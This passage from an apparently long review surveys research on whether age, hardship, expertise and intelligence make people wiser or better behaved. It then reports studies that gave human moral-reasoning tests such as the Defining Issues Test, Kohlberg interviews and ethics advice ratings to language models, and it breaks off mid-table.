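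If aging itself does make people more generous, the reason may be a change in their priorities rather than anything they have learned. According to socioemotional selectivity theory, people who feel they have little time left care less about acquiring knowledge and more about what is emotionally meaningful, such as helping others. Language models do not grow old, so this cause would have no obvious counterpart in them.

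### Hard events and reflection

Wisdom scores hardly rise with age, even though older people have been through more illnesses, losses and failures, so such events alone cannot be enough to make a person wise. The psychologists Judith Glück and Susan Bluck proposed that people grow wiser from hard events only if they have certain resources. These include a sense that they can cope with what they cannot control, openness to new experience, a habit of reflecting, and skill in handling emotions, including sympathy for others.

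Weststrate and Glück examined the part of this theory about reflection by comparing people's wisdom scores with how they talked about difficult events in their own lives. Wiser people tended to explore what the event meant and how it had changed them, though they did not reflect more often than others. Other people focused on how things had turned out well in the end, which was associated with being better adjusted but not with being wiser.

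Suppose two people lose their businesses. One says it was a blessing because it led to a better job. The other keeps asking why they ignored their accountant's warnings for a year, and realizes that when afraid of bad news, they ignore their children too. The first may be happier, but the second has learned something that could help with the next problem.

Other findings fit the theory. In *Wisdom and Psychosocial Functioning in Later Life*, a study of 163 people aged 68 to 77, those who scored higher on the Berlin test were more open to experience and more interested in the psychological reasons for people's behavior. The Berlin group found that thinking style and creativity together explained more of the variation in wisdom scores than intelligence or personality did. People scored higher if they liked to evaluate and compare, tolerated ambiguity and were willing to go beyond existing rules.

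All of this evidence is correlational. Wisdom may lead people to explore their past, rather than the other way around. Wise people may also simply tell more thoughtful stories about their past, which raters then score more highly.

Studies that follow people over time are a better test. Anna Dorfman, Igor Grossmann and colleagues followed adults for a year and repeatedly asked them about the worst recent event in their lives and how they had reasoned about it. On average, the participants did not become wiser. A year may be too short for the kind of growth that Glück and Bluck had in mind, but the result is evidence against the popular idea that adversity usually makes people wiser. One obstacle may be that hardships such as divorce make it difficult for people not to focus on themselves, and *Wisdom in Context* reports that people think less wisely when they focus on themselves.

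### Therapists and people nominated as wise

The Berlin group expected clinical psychologists, who spend years thinking about other people's troubles, to do well on its test of advice about life problems, and they did. In *What predicts wisdom-related performance?*, 36 female clinical psychologists and 54 highly educated women in other professions responded to two problems about planning a life. Training and practice in clinical psychology predicted the scores better than any measure of personality or intelligence. They explained 15% of the variation by themselves, which is equivalent to a correlation of about .39.

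Even so, the clinicians averaged only 3.8 out of 7 across two studies, and the Berlin group generally requires a score above 5 on every criterion to call an answer wise.

People who choose to become therapists may already be unusually thoughtful about human problems. The researchers tried to account for this by measuring intelligence and personality, and found that the effect of profession overlapped somewhat with that of personality. But two women with the same openness score may still differ in how much they care about other people's problems, and the one who cares more is more likely to become a therapist.

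Comparing clinicians at different stages of their careers could help separate learning from selection. *Occupational settings facilitating wisdom-related knowledge* included 12 clinicians aged 26 to 37 and 12 aged 65 to 82. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only a very large benefit from the extra decades of practice. A better design would test students before their training and again years later, alongside similar students who enter other professions.

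Psychologists might also do well because psychologists designed the test. To check this, the Berlin group asked a panel of people from outside psychology to nominate wise public figures. The panel considered 156 people, and 21 met its criteria and took part. They were 64 years old on average, and none was a psychologist. They did at least as well as clinical psychologists of similar age, and scored highest of any group on a problem about a friend who calls to say they have decided to commit suicide.

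High scores on the test therefore do not merely reflect professional jargon. But the nominees' scores are weak evidence that experience makes people wise, because the panel chose them for seeming wise, whatever the reason. These comparisons also did not include how the therapists or nominees treated anyone.

### Professional ethicists

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust studied the conduct of ethics professors, who know more than almost anyone about moral arguments. They usually compared the ethicists with philosophers in other specialties, and sometimes also with professors outside philosophy. The other philosophers are often the more informative comparison, because they have similar training and jobs but spend less time on ethics.

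*The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) reports on a questionnaire sent to 980 professors in five American states, 573 of whom replied. It asked for their views on issues such as eating meat and giving to charity, and later what they did themselves. The researchers checked some of the answers against voting records and membership lists. They also emailed professors, posing as students with questions about matters such as office hours, and counted the replies.

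The table combines the questionnaire results with those from the voting records and emails, all reported in *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014).

| Measure | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Professors in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded votes per year | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Replied to a student's email | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Ate the meat of a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
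| Registered as an organ donor | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| No contact with their mother for over 30 days | 10% | 11% | 8% |
| Gave at least 3% of their income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |

The clearest difference is that ethicists reported giving much more to charity than other philosophers did. But Schwitzgebel and Rust also promised half of the professors a $10 donation to charity for completing the questionnaire. This raised the response rate of other philosophers from 59% to 67%, while the ethicists' rate stayed at 59%. The two results point in opposite directions, and the first relies on self-reports.

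Self-reports were sometimes unreliable. Of 122 professors who said they answered every student's email and who received all three test messages, only 31% replied to all three.

Schwitzgebel and Rust also observed that audiences at ethics sessions of philosophy conferences talked during presentations and left cups behind about as often as audiences at other sessions. Among library philosophy books that were off the shelf, 8.5% of ethics books were missing or over a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of other books, though these figures reflect the conduct of everyone who borrows such books, including students.

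Most of these comparisons could detect only moderate or large differences on their own, so Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 measures, with about 18,000 observations. Ethicists fell short of the relevant norm 20.8% of the time and other philosophers 21.1% of the time. The margin of error for the difference ran from 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favor to 0.8 points against them. Emails and conference behavior make up most of the observations, but giving every measure equal weight produced a similar result (30.1% for ethicists and 31.0% for other philosophers).

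Ethicists did have stricter moral opinions. Sixty percent said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. Yet they were about as likely as the others to have eaten it at their last evening meal. But more of them said they never ate it (27%, against 20% and 14%), so their views may have influenced a minority.

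Overall, ethicists did not act more consistently with their own opinions than the other two groups did. The average correlation between opinion and conduct was .16 for ethicists and .15 for each of the other groups. On voting, the correlation was higher for ethicists (.36, against .14 and .01), but they did not vote more often. Schwitzgebel and Rust suggest that ethicists may have adjusted their opinions to match their habits, so that those who rarely voted concluded that voting was not very important.

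Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) argue in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* that these results are a problem for the view that explicit reasoning strongly influences behavior. Ethicists have more moral competence than most people, but they did not behave noticeably better than their colleagues. By the same reasoning, a language model's ability to explain Kant or argue about animal rights is weak evidence of how it will behave.

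Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the questionnaire with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Again, ethicists behaved no better on the great majority of issues. Their opinions were not consistently stricter either, and on some issues they were more lenient. The exception was eating meat, which ethicists condemned more strongly and reported doing less. But the American and European samples differed more from each other than ethicists did from other professors, so culture seems to matter more than expertise here.

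### Objections to the studies of ethicists

Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* discusses the German study under the headline claim that such research cannot answer the question. One reason to agree is that the measures are rather minor. Schwitzgebel and Rust concede that they counted what was convenient and did not examine whether ethicists speak more gently to their children or are better at resisting a false ideology. Ethicists could be better in ways that matter more than how they handle cups and emails.

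*The moral behavior of ethicists and the role of the philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, 2014) considers another objection, that ethicists' job is to defend moral norms and they have no special duty to live by them. This may excuse the ethicists, but it does not explain the finding. If understanding the case against eating meat were enough to make people stop, ethicists would stop whether or not it was part of their job.

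The comparison groups also limit what the studies can show. All the participants were professors, and almost all behaved well by some standards. About 96% voted in the 2008 presidential election, compared with 62% of eligible Americans. The results therefore suggest that specializing in ethics does little to improve the behavior of people who are already highly educated, but they don't show that someone with no moral education would behave just as well.

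Selection could also hide a real benefit of studying ethics. Schwitzgebel and Rust raise the possibility that people with weak moral emotions are drawn to ethics and then reason their way up to average behavior. Ethicists may also think no more than anyone else about the moral questions in their daily lives, because their work is too abstract.

An experiment with students avoids the problem of who chooses to become an ethicist. Scientific American describes a study of almost 500 students, half of whom discussed the ethics of eating meat in class while the other half discussed charitable giving. In the first group, the share of meal purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45%, although Schwitzgebel had predicted no effect. Moral argument can therefore change what people do, at least on this issue. Meat was also the exception among the German-speaking ethicists, so the result may not extend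 to other moral questions.

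## Laboratory experiments on cooperation, honesty and biased reasoning

Government records show who gave or voted but not why. In a laboratory game, researchers decide what each act costs and who benefits, so they can change the incentives and see whether more intelligent people respond differently. More intelligent groups learn to cooperate much more when cooperation earns them more in the long run, but intelligence makes little consistent difference to how generous people are when giving only costs them money.

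### Three games

*The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) describes the dictator game as the standard measure of altruism. In this game, one player, the dictator, decides how much money to share and earns the most by giving nothing.

In the public goods game, several players each decide how much of their money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among them. Suppose four players have $10 each and the experimenter doubles the pot. A player who puts in $1 gets back only 50 cents, but the group gains $1. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with $20, but a player who contributes nothing while the others contribute everything ends up with $25. According to *The games economists play*, people in Western countries regularly contribute 40% to 60% of their money, but new economics graduate students contributed only 20%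 in a series of experiments by Marwell and Ames.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from the main experiments on intelligence and are in points, which the experimenters exchange for money.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You 48, partner 48 | You 12, partner 50 |
| You defect | You 50, partner 12 | You 25, partner 25 |

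If the game lasts one round, you earn more by defecting whatever your partner does (50 instead of 48 if they cooperate, 25 instead of 12 if they defect). The same is true for your partner, so if you both reason this way, you get 25 each when you could have had 48.

### When cooperation pays

Repeating the game changes this, because your partner can respond to what you did. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another round with the same partner, who cooperates until you defect and then defects for the rest of the game. If you always cooperate, you can expect to earn

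48 + 48δ + 48δ² + … = 48/(1 − δ)

If you defect at once, you earn 50 in the first round and 25 in every later one, for an expected total of 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

48/(1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 48 ≥ 50 − 25δ, so δ must be at least 2/25, or 0.08. The numerator is the gain from defecting once against a cooperator (50 − 48), and the denominator is the difference between the payoffs for exploiting a cooperator (50) and for mutual defection (25).

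With a 75% chance of another round, a game lasts four rounds on average. Cooperation then earns 192 points and immediate defection 125.

This calculation assumes a cooperative partner. Against someone who always defects, you lose 13 points by cooperating in the first round (12 instead of 25). At δ = 0.75, you gain 67 points by cooperating with a cooperative partner, so cooperation is worth trying if the chance of having such a partner is at least 16% (13 / (13 + 67)). At δ = 0.5, the gain is only 21 points, and the required chance rises to 38%. Players therefore need more trust to start cooperating when the game is likely to end soon.

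### Groups sorted by intelligence

*Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) tested whether intelligence affects how people play such games. Its experiments included 792 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Warwick who had never taken a course in game theory. In the main experiments, participants first took Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns. Two days later they played in groups of people with similar scores. The researchers did not tell them how they had formed the groups, and when they asked about 100 participants afterwards, only one or two had guessed.

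Each session lasted 45 minutes. Participants played a series of repeated games, each with a new partner, and each round usually had a 75% chance of being followed by another. In the first five games of the prisoner's dilemma, high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally often. Their cooperation rates then diverged, until the high scorers cooperated 80% to 90% of the time and the low scorers about 40%.

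More intelligent people did not cooperate more at the start, nor were they more likely to say afterwards that they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt good. This suggests that they were not simply nicer. Agreeable people cooperated more from the first round, by about 10 percentage points, but this difference shrank as they gained experience.

Proto and colleagues thought that less intelligent players might lose sight of a good plan when breaking it brought an immediate gain. They tested this with other games. In the stag hunt, two players who both choose "stag" get 48 each, and a player who switches to "hare" gets only 25, so neither is tempted to switch. In the battle of the sexes, players get nothing unless they choose different actions, which earn one of them 48 and the other 25. The fair solution is to take turns getting the 48. In a modified version, both players can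 settle for 48 each, but either can get 52 by leaving the other with 12.

| Game | Immediate gain from breaking a good pattern | Chance of another round | Difference between high-scoring and low-scoring groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 points | 75% | Large: 80–90% cooperation against about 40% |
| Battle of the sexes with compromise | 4 points | 75% | High scorers compromised more |
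| Stag hunt | None | 75% | None |
| Battle of the sexes | None | 75% | Similar earnings, but high scorers took turns more |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 points | 50% | Small: low cooperation in nearly all sessions |

The pattern fits the hypothesis well. Low scorers were also more likely to defect right after a round in which both players had cooperated. The researchers count this as an error because it gains 2 points and usually loses many more. Each error made the partner warier, so small differences in consistency grew into a large difference between groups.

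Choosing a good strategy mattered as well as sticking to it. In the last five games, the low-scoring groups used the strategy of always defecting about 44% of the time, although strategies that cooperate with cooperators would have earned 28% more. Experience explains part of this difference, since high scorers decided faster and so played more games in the session. But the groups also differed when the researchers compared them after equal numbers of rounds.

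The results for the shorter prisoner's dilemma show that intelligent people are not unconditional cooperators. Under the formula above, cooperation can still be worthwhile at δ = 0.5, but it requires more trust. Most high-scoring groups did not achieve cooperation, though in one session cooperation among high scorers rose over time.

### Mixed groups

People are rarely sorted by intelligence outside a laboratory. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) compared groups sorted by intelligence with mixed groups, using 214 people in Heidelberg and the same payoffs. Over the first 20 games, low-scoring groups cooperated about 22% less than mixed groups, and high-scoring groups about 10% more. The mixed groups later caught up with the high-scoring groups, but the low-scoring groups stayed behind. Less intelligent players therefore seem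 to learn to cooperate from more intelligent partners.

Some of this came at the expense of the more intelligent players, who earned less in mixed groups than among themselves. They also became less willing to cooperate again after a partner had defected. In the researchers' model, this is a sensible response, because forgiving strategies earn less when partners make more mistakes. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because intelligent players put less trust in less able partners.

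Comparisons between colleges point the same way. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* cites a pooled analysis of repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which students cooperated 5% to 8% more for every 100-point increase in their college's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. This is weaker evidence than an experiment in which researchers form the groups, because colleges differ in many other ways.

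### Giving and cooperating only once

If intelligent people cooperate more because they expect to gain from it later, they should cooperate no more than others when they won't play the same partner again. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2017), in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, tested this with 162 Spanish students. The students first played ten single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, then three repeated games of ten rounds, each with one partner.

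In the single rounds, students who were better at abstract reasoning cooperated less. In the first repeated game, they cooperated more when the researchers controlled for what each student expected the partner to do. In the second and third, reasoning ability no longer made a difference. The better reasoners also predicted their partners' choices more accurately at first. They seem to have understood sooner what each game rewarded, and the others caught up with practice.

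These students had also played the dictator game, where better reasoners gave slightly less (a correlation of −.17). Results from other studies of one-time giving are mixed. In their draft, Elinder and Erixson list four studies in which more intelligent people gave less, three in which they gave more, and two that found no association.

The evidence that more intelligent people are more generous includes an experiment by Chen and colleagues with 96 participants, described in *This Charming Personality Trait Is A Sign Of High IQ* (Dean, 2022). Participants with higher SAT mathematics scores gave more, but those with better college grades gave less in the dictator game, so the result depended on how the researchers measured ability. With 96 participants, a correlation also has a margin of error of about .20 either way.

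On the other side, Ogawa, Kawamura and Matsushita (2018), in *The Higher the Cognitive ability of, and/or the Younger, the Dictator*, studied 259 Japanese adults who played the dictator in a dictator game and concluded that people with higher ability are more selfish. Their data hardly support such a strong claim. The correlation between ability and giving was only −.06, and ability was no longer significant once they controlled for age. Older people had much lower test scores and tended to give a little more, which could by itself produce a weak negative correlation.

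Larger samples suggest that the true association between intelligence and giving is close to zero. In a representative sample of 1,000 American adults in 2016, IQ correlated at −.03 with giving in the dictator game. *Preferences and skills* (Sandewall, 2009) examined 895 people who played the ultimatum game, in which the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing. Cognitive ability had no effect on what people offered and only a small effect on how they responded to offers.

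Intelligence may matter more when being kind takes some thought. Han, Shi and colleagues (2012), in *Intelligence and Prosocial Behavior*, found that more intelligent children were more prosocial than others in complicated tasks but not in simple ones. The cost of giving matters too. *Social Preferences and Cognitive Reflection* studied players who decided how to divide money in a dictator game. Those who resisted the tempting wrong answers on a short test generally cared less about how the money was divided, but they gave significantly more when giving cost them nothing.

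One large study is evidence against the idea that intelligent people cooperate less in one-shot games. According to Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, Burks and colleagues had 1,000 trainee truck drivers play a single prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first. Proto and colleagues report that trainees with higher IQs sent more money as first movers and, as second movers, returned more to generous partners and less to selfish ones. Even in a single round, a first mover has a reason to be generous if the partner is likely to repay it, and the more intelligent trainees were better at predicting what others would do.

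### Cheating when nobody can check

People can cooperate in a repeated game for purely selfish reasons, so it is useful to test honesty when a lie benefits the liar and nobody can detect it. In *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth* (2017), Ruffle and Tobol had 427 Israeli soldiers roll a die in private and report the number. Each point they reported let them leave the base half an hour earlier on a Thursday afternoon. Nobody could prove that a particular soldier had lied, but a group that reports an average well above 3.5 almost certainly includes liars.

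Ruffle and Tobol found that soldiers with higher scores on the army's entrance test were more honest on average, and they found the same in 156 civilians who received cash. This is some of the best evidence that intelligent people behave better even when they could profit from behaving badly, but it does not show why. Clever soldiers may care more about honesty, or they may worry that reporting a six on the die will look suspicious.

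Mental abilities can also help people lie. Talwar and Lee (2008) told children aged three to eight not to look at a toy, then left them alone with it. Most looked, and many then denied it. Children with better self-control and a better understanding of what others believe were better at keeping up the lie, for instance by pretending not to know what the toy was.

In adults, the effect of self-control on honesty seems to depend on how honest a person usually is. Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020) scanned people's brains while they played a game in which they could cheat for money. People who usually cheated showed more activity in regions associated with cognitive control when they were honest, and people who were usually honest showed more when they cheated. The study was small, and brain activity is an indirect measure of control. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that more self-control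 always makes people more honest.

### Numeracy and political data

Intelligent people might at least be expected to judge evidence more fairly. Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017) with 1,111 American adults. Some participants saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
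| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The rash improved in only 75% of those who used the cream, compared with 84% of those who did not. The cream can still look effective because a larger number of people improved with it than without it. Participants who scored higher on numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, were better at seeing that the rate of improvement was lower with the cream.

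Other participants saw the same numbers as results about crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column labels for some participants, so that the correct answer favored gun control in one version and opposed it in the other. People now did better when the correct answer suited their politics. Among highly numerate participants, this advantage was about 45 percentage points, compared with 25 among the less numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, doing the arithmetic only when they dislike the obvious reading.

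That conclusion has not held up well. Smaller replications had mixed results, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) then repeated the experiment with a large, representative American sample. Participants again judged the data in line with their politics, but those with greater numerical ability were not more biased.

The basic partisan bias is much better established. Ditto and colleagues (2019) pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants and found an average correlation of about .25 between people's politics and how favorably they judged the same kind of information. Liberals and conservatives were about equally biased. Some of this may be reasonable, since people who already have good evidence for a view should be more skeptical of a study that contradicts it. That justification is weaker for the handgun table, because participants were asked only what the numbers showed.

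### Seeing bias in others

People could correct such biases if they noticed them, but most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) described several well-known thinking errors to participants, including 482 students in one study, and asked how likely they and other people were to make each one. Participants usually rated themselves as less susceptible. The blind spot was no smaller in more intelligent people, and if anything it was slightly larger.

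Intelligent people who rate themselves as less prone to these errors may be partly right, because higher scorers do avoid some of them more often. But West and colleagues found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors. Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) developed a separate questionnaire for the blind spot and found that it measured something distinct from intelligence. The safest conclusion is that intelligence does not protect people from the blind spot, while there is much weaker support for the claim that it makes the blind spot worse.

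### Aims and incentives

Most of these results make sense if intelligence helps people pursue the aims they bring to a task and respond to its incentives. That would explain why the better reasoners in Spain cooperated less in single rounds and more in the first repeated game. It would also explain why intelligence does little to reduce political bias, since people who want their side to be right have little reason to look for their own mistakes. It explains less well why the more intelligent soldiers were more honest, unless they already valued honesty more.

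Personality does not explain much more. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) pooled 770 studies of personality and behavior in economic games, and the strongest average correlation was only .26. The rules of a game can matter far more. In Warwick, the high-scoring groups lost most of their cooperation when the expected game was shorter.

The same cause could affect an AI system that has goals and can foresee the consequences of its actions. Such a system might cooperate reliably while it expects to deal with the same people again, and stop when it does not. Researchers have since had language models play some of these games, so this can be checked.

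## Human tests of wisdom and moral judgement given to AI models

Language models do very well on tests of moral reasoning that psychologists designed for people. Some score as high as graduate students, and readers find their moral advice about as useful as a professional ethicist's. But models have overlooked one-word changes that turn a cruel act into a harmless one, so a high score is weaker evidence of good judgment in a model than in a person. The tests also cover only the judgments models write when asked, which may differ from what they do when carrying out a task.

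### The Defining Issues Test

In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave seven models the multiple-choice test in which people rank considerations by importance. They used five of the six original stories, because most of the models would not respond to the sixth, in which a doctor considers giving a suffering patient an overdose. They also wrote four new stories that could not have been in the models' training text. They presented each story with the considerations and answers in 48 different orders, because the order of options can affect a model's choice.

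The table compares the P score, which reflects how highly a test taker ranks postconventional considerations, with typical human scores.

| Test taker | P score |
|---|---|
| Junior high school students | about 20 |
| GPT-3 | 29.8 |
| Senior high school students | about 30 |
| Random ranking | 30.6 |
| College students and average adults | 40–46 |
| Graduate students | 53–63 |
| GPT-4 | 55.7 |

GPT-4 scored like a graduate student, and most of the other models scored like college students or average adults. GPT-3, the oldest model, did no better than chance. It often picked the considerations in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, regardless of their content.

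By coincidence, ranking at random also earns about the same score as a high school senior. A senior who scores 30 has usually read the story and thinks some considerations matter more than others, while GPT-3 got the same score without any sign of such preferences. The human norms would therefore be misleading if applied to GPT-3.

GPT-4's score is harder to dismiss. One possible explanation is that its training text included the stories or discussions of them, since the Heinz dilemma is in many textbooks. The results only partly fit this explanation. All the models did poorly on two of the original stories, and most did well on a new one, about whether a programmer should attend a friend's wedding or fix an urgent bug. But GPT-4 did poorly on another new story, in which an Indian teacher can rent a home only if he hides from his vegetarian neighbors that he eats meat. Because the results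 varied so much between stories, GPT-4's average is a poor guide to how it would respond to another one.

Other early studies used related tests. *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023) reports that ChatGPT did about as well as undergraduates on a version with three stories. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* used the Moral Competence Test, in which people rate arguments on both sides of a dilemma from −4 to 4. People score well if they recognize good arguments even against their own view. In a story about workers who act against their company, GPT-4 gave a Kohlberg Stage 2 argument against the workers an average rating of 2.26, but gave a Stage 2 argument in their favor only 0.32. Its ratings seem to have depended partly on which side an argument supported.

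### Kohlberg's stages

In the Defining Issues Test, a model only has to recognize good considerations. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues came closer to Kohlberg's interviews by having 13 newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, write their own answers to six dilemmas. They presented each dilemma with three kinds of instructions. An AI judge then assigned each of the more than 600 answers to one of Kohlberg's stages.

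| Stage | Answers by AI models | Typical share for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

Stage 6 reasoning is very rare in people, yet one model, Qwen3-235B, averaged 6.00. Even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. Larger models tended to score higher (a correlation of .52), but with only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to above .8. The average rose from 5.20 to 5.61 when the models were told to answer as a moral philosopher, but the difference could be due to chance.

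Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism". They suggest that post-training taught the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally precedes it in people. This is plausible, because developers reward answers that appeal to rights, dignity and the avoidance of harm, and Kohlberg defined his highest stages in similar terms. But as Kasat and colleagues acknowledge, this similarity makes their argument partly circular. If the training and the scoring reward the same phrases, a high score doesn't show whether any reasoning lies behind them. The AI judges had similar training, so they may also give those phrases higher scores.

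As a partial check, the researchers looked at a programming model that had probably received less moral training. They report that it used fewer moral words and had a lower average stage. However, their figures do not support the claim about stage, because the model averaged 5.33, while Qwen3-32B, a general model of similar size from the same company, averaged 5.00.

They also found three medium-sized models that tended to give Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that seemed typical of Stage 3 or 4. This mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, not choices. It would be a clearer sign of empty rhetoric if a model argued that life matters more than property and then recommended that Heinz let his wife die.

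### Moral advice

Readers can also judge moral advice without relying on Kohlberg's theory. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The news site The Decoder reports that participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

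Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) write in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that some of these columns were probably in GPT-4o's training text. They avoided this problem in their own study, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, by using 20 columns the newspaper published after GPT-4 came out. They also showed GPT-4 one example of Appiah's writing so that the two sets of advice would have a similar style.

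In the first experiment, raters did not know who had written the advice. Some rated the usefulness of single pieces of advice from 1 to 7, and GPT-4's scored 0.11 points higher on average, with a margin of error from 0.26 points lower to 0.48 points higher. Others read both pieces of advice and chose GPT-4's as the more useful one 57% of the time. The figure was 59.6% for online participants, 51.3% for business students, and 55.5% for a panel of academics and clergy.

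The expert panel matters most, because experts may notice flaws that others miss. But only 11 experts made these choices, and their result is compatible with a true preference for GPT-4 anywhere from about 34% to 75%. The study shows that ordinary readers like GPT-4's advice about as much as Appiah's, but it provides much weaker evidence about experts' preferences.

Another 642 people took part in the second experiment. Those who saw only the dilemmas said they would rather consult an AI than a human expert in 27.4% of cases. Others read advice from both. Those who were told the source of each piece found the AI's advice more useful in 46.8% of cases, compared with 53.7% among those who weren't told. The increase from 27.4% is partly due to a change in the question, because the first group said whom they would consult and the others judged which advice was more useful. The gap between 46.8%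 and 53.7% is clearer evidence that people like the same advice less if they know an AI wrote it.

These ratings do not show whether anyone would have done better by following the advice. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reports that Appiah attributed the results to the AI's persuasiveness and to the AI having found a "cultural average". An average of what thoughtful people would say is probably decent advice in most cases and is likely to please most readers, but a good adviser sometimes has to say things that the person asking and most readers would rather not hear.

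In four of the 20 dilemmas, people preferred the AI less often after seeing its advice. These dilemmas were less emotional than the others, and one was about moving other people's unattended beach gear. Appiah had told readers clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice had been more abstract.

### Style and the moral Turing test

Raters may also reward good writing. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and Fernandes report that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's explanations of why acts were right or wrong above undergraduates' explanations on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. The comparison used only ten pairs of explanations. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the higher ratings to style.

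Raters in that study could tell better than chance which explanations came from a computer. For *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected decisions and short justifications from 30 people and two early GPT-3.5 models for 60 scenarios, some moral and some not. They then paid 153 other people for each correct guess about whether a person or a model had written a response. These raters were right 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. The newer model was easier to recognize, perhaps because its writing was more polished.

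In dilemmas that require directly harming someone, such as pushing a man off a bridge to save five others, raters agreed more with the models' responses than with people's. Across all the scenarios, however, they agreed less with responses they believed an AI had written, whether or not they were right about the source. Length, typing errors and words such as "I" affected these beliefs, so a typo could make raters agree more with a judgment by making it seem human.

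Both models are several years old, so the detection rates are weak evidence about current models. The influence of style and of beliefs about the author is more likely to last, because it comes from the raters.

### Kidneys, trolleys and indecision

Other studies compare the choices that chatbots and people make. A team led by Hadi Hosseini at Penn State asked several chatbots which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, number of dependents, health and drinking habits, and hundreds of people had answered the same questions in earlier studies. Fetzer (2026) reports in *Who gets the kidney?* that the chatbots often weighed these traits differently from people. They tended to base a decision on one trait, such as drinking, while people balanced several.

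People often chose to flip a coin when they had the option, but the chatbots almost never did. This looks like a lack of wisdom, because most definitions of wisdom include recognizing uncertainty. But Hosseini points out that a person may also choose the coin to avoid responsibility. A better test would include some pairs of patients with equal claims and some with a clear difference, to see whether a model uses the coin only when the claims are equal.

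Models can be less decisive when they answer in their own words. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, from December 2025, reports the answers two OpenAI models gave when asked the same questions 1,000 times each. Asked whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, GPT-4o recommended diverting it in 41.5% of its answers and advised against it in 30.7%. In 26.1% it avoided a clear answer, for instance by discussing how complex ethical choices are. The other model, o1-mini, recommended diverting the trolley in 99.2% of its answers.

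When saving the five meant pushing a man off a bridge, GPT-4o never recommended pushing him. The other model recommended it in 40.1% of its answers, advised against it in 19.4% and refused to answer in 33.1%. A person who gave a different answer each time would seem to have no settled view. GPT-4o's "view" of the trolley problem is equally unclear, and a study that asked only once could have reported either answer.

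### Changes in wording

If a model understands a moral question, its answer should change when the meaning changes and stay the same when only the presentation changes. Models have failed in both ways. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

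In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues tested whether models notice changes in meaning. They took 30 short descriptions of good or bad acts from earlier research and changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, so that each described a different act. Then they had 374 Americans rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both. They told the people and the models that strange wording was not a mistake. The table shows average ratings for four of the acts.

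| Original act and change | People: original | People: changed | GPT-4o-mini: original | GPT-4o-mini: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
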